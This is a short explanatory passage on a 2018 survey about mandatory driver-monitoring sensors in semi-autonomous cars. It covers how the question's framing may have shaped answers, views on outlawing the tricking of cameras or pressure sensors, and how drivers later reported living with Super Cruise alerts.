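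The question about mandatory sensors opened with a story in which Tommy is texting "out of boredom" when his semi-autonomous car fails to detect a pedestrian and hits them. The car has no sensor to remind him to watch the road. A question that opens with an injured pedestrian will probably get more support for sensors than one that opens with a camera filming the driver.

About two-thirds also thought it should be illegal for a driver to trick a camera (66%) or a pressure sensor (67%). But 72% wanted buyers to be able to refuse to share the car's data with the manufacturer, even to improve safety. A carmaker could satisfy both groups if the car analysed the images itself without sending them anywhere.

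These answers are from 2018, and many drivers have since used cars with such monitoring. Few of the American Super Cruise users surveyed in 2021 said that alerts had made them do other things less often, so drivers can tolerate a monitor without changing their habits.

The sensor missing from Tommy's car would have enforced supervision, although a Level 3 system is supposed to require only that the person inside be ready to take over. The 64% who wanted such sensors may have pictured a less capable car, or they may have expected the person to keep watching even when the car's designers did not expect it.
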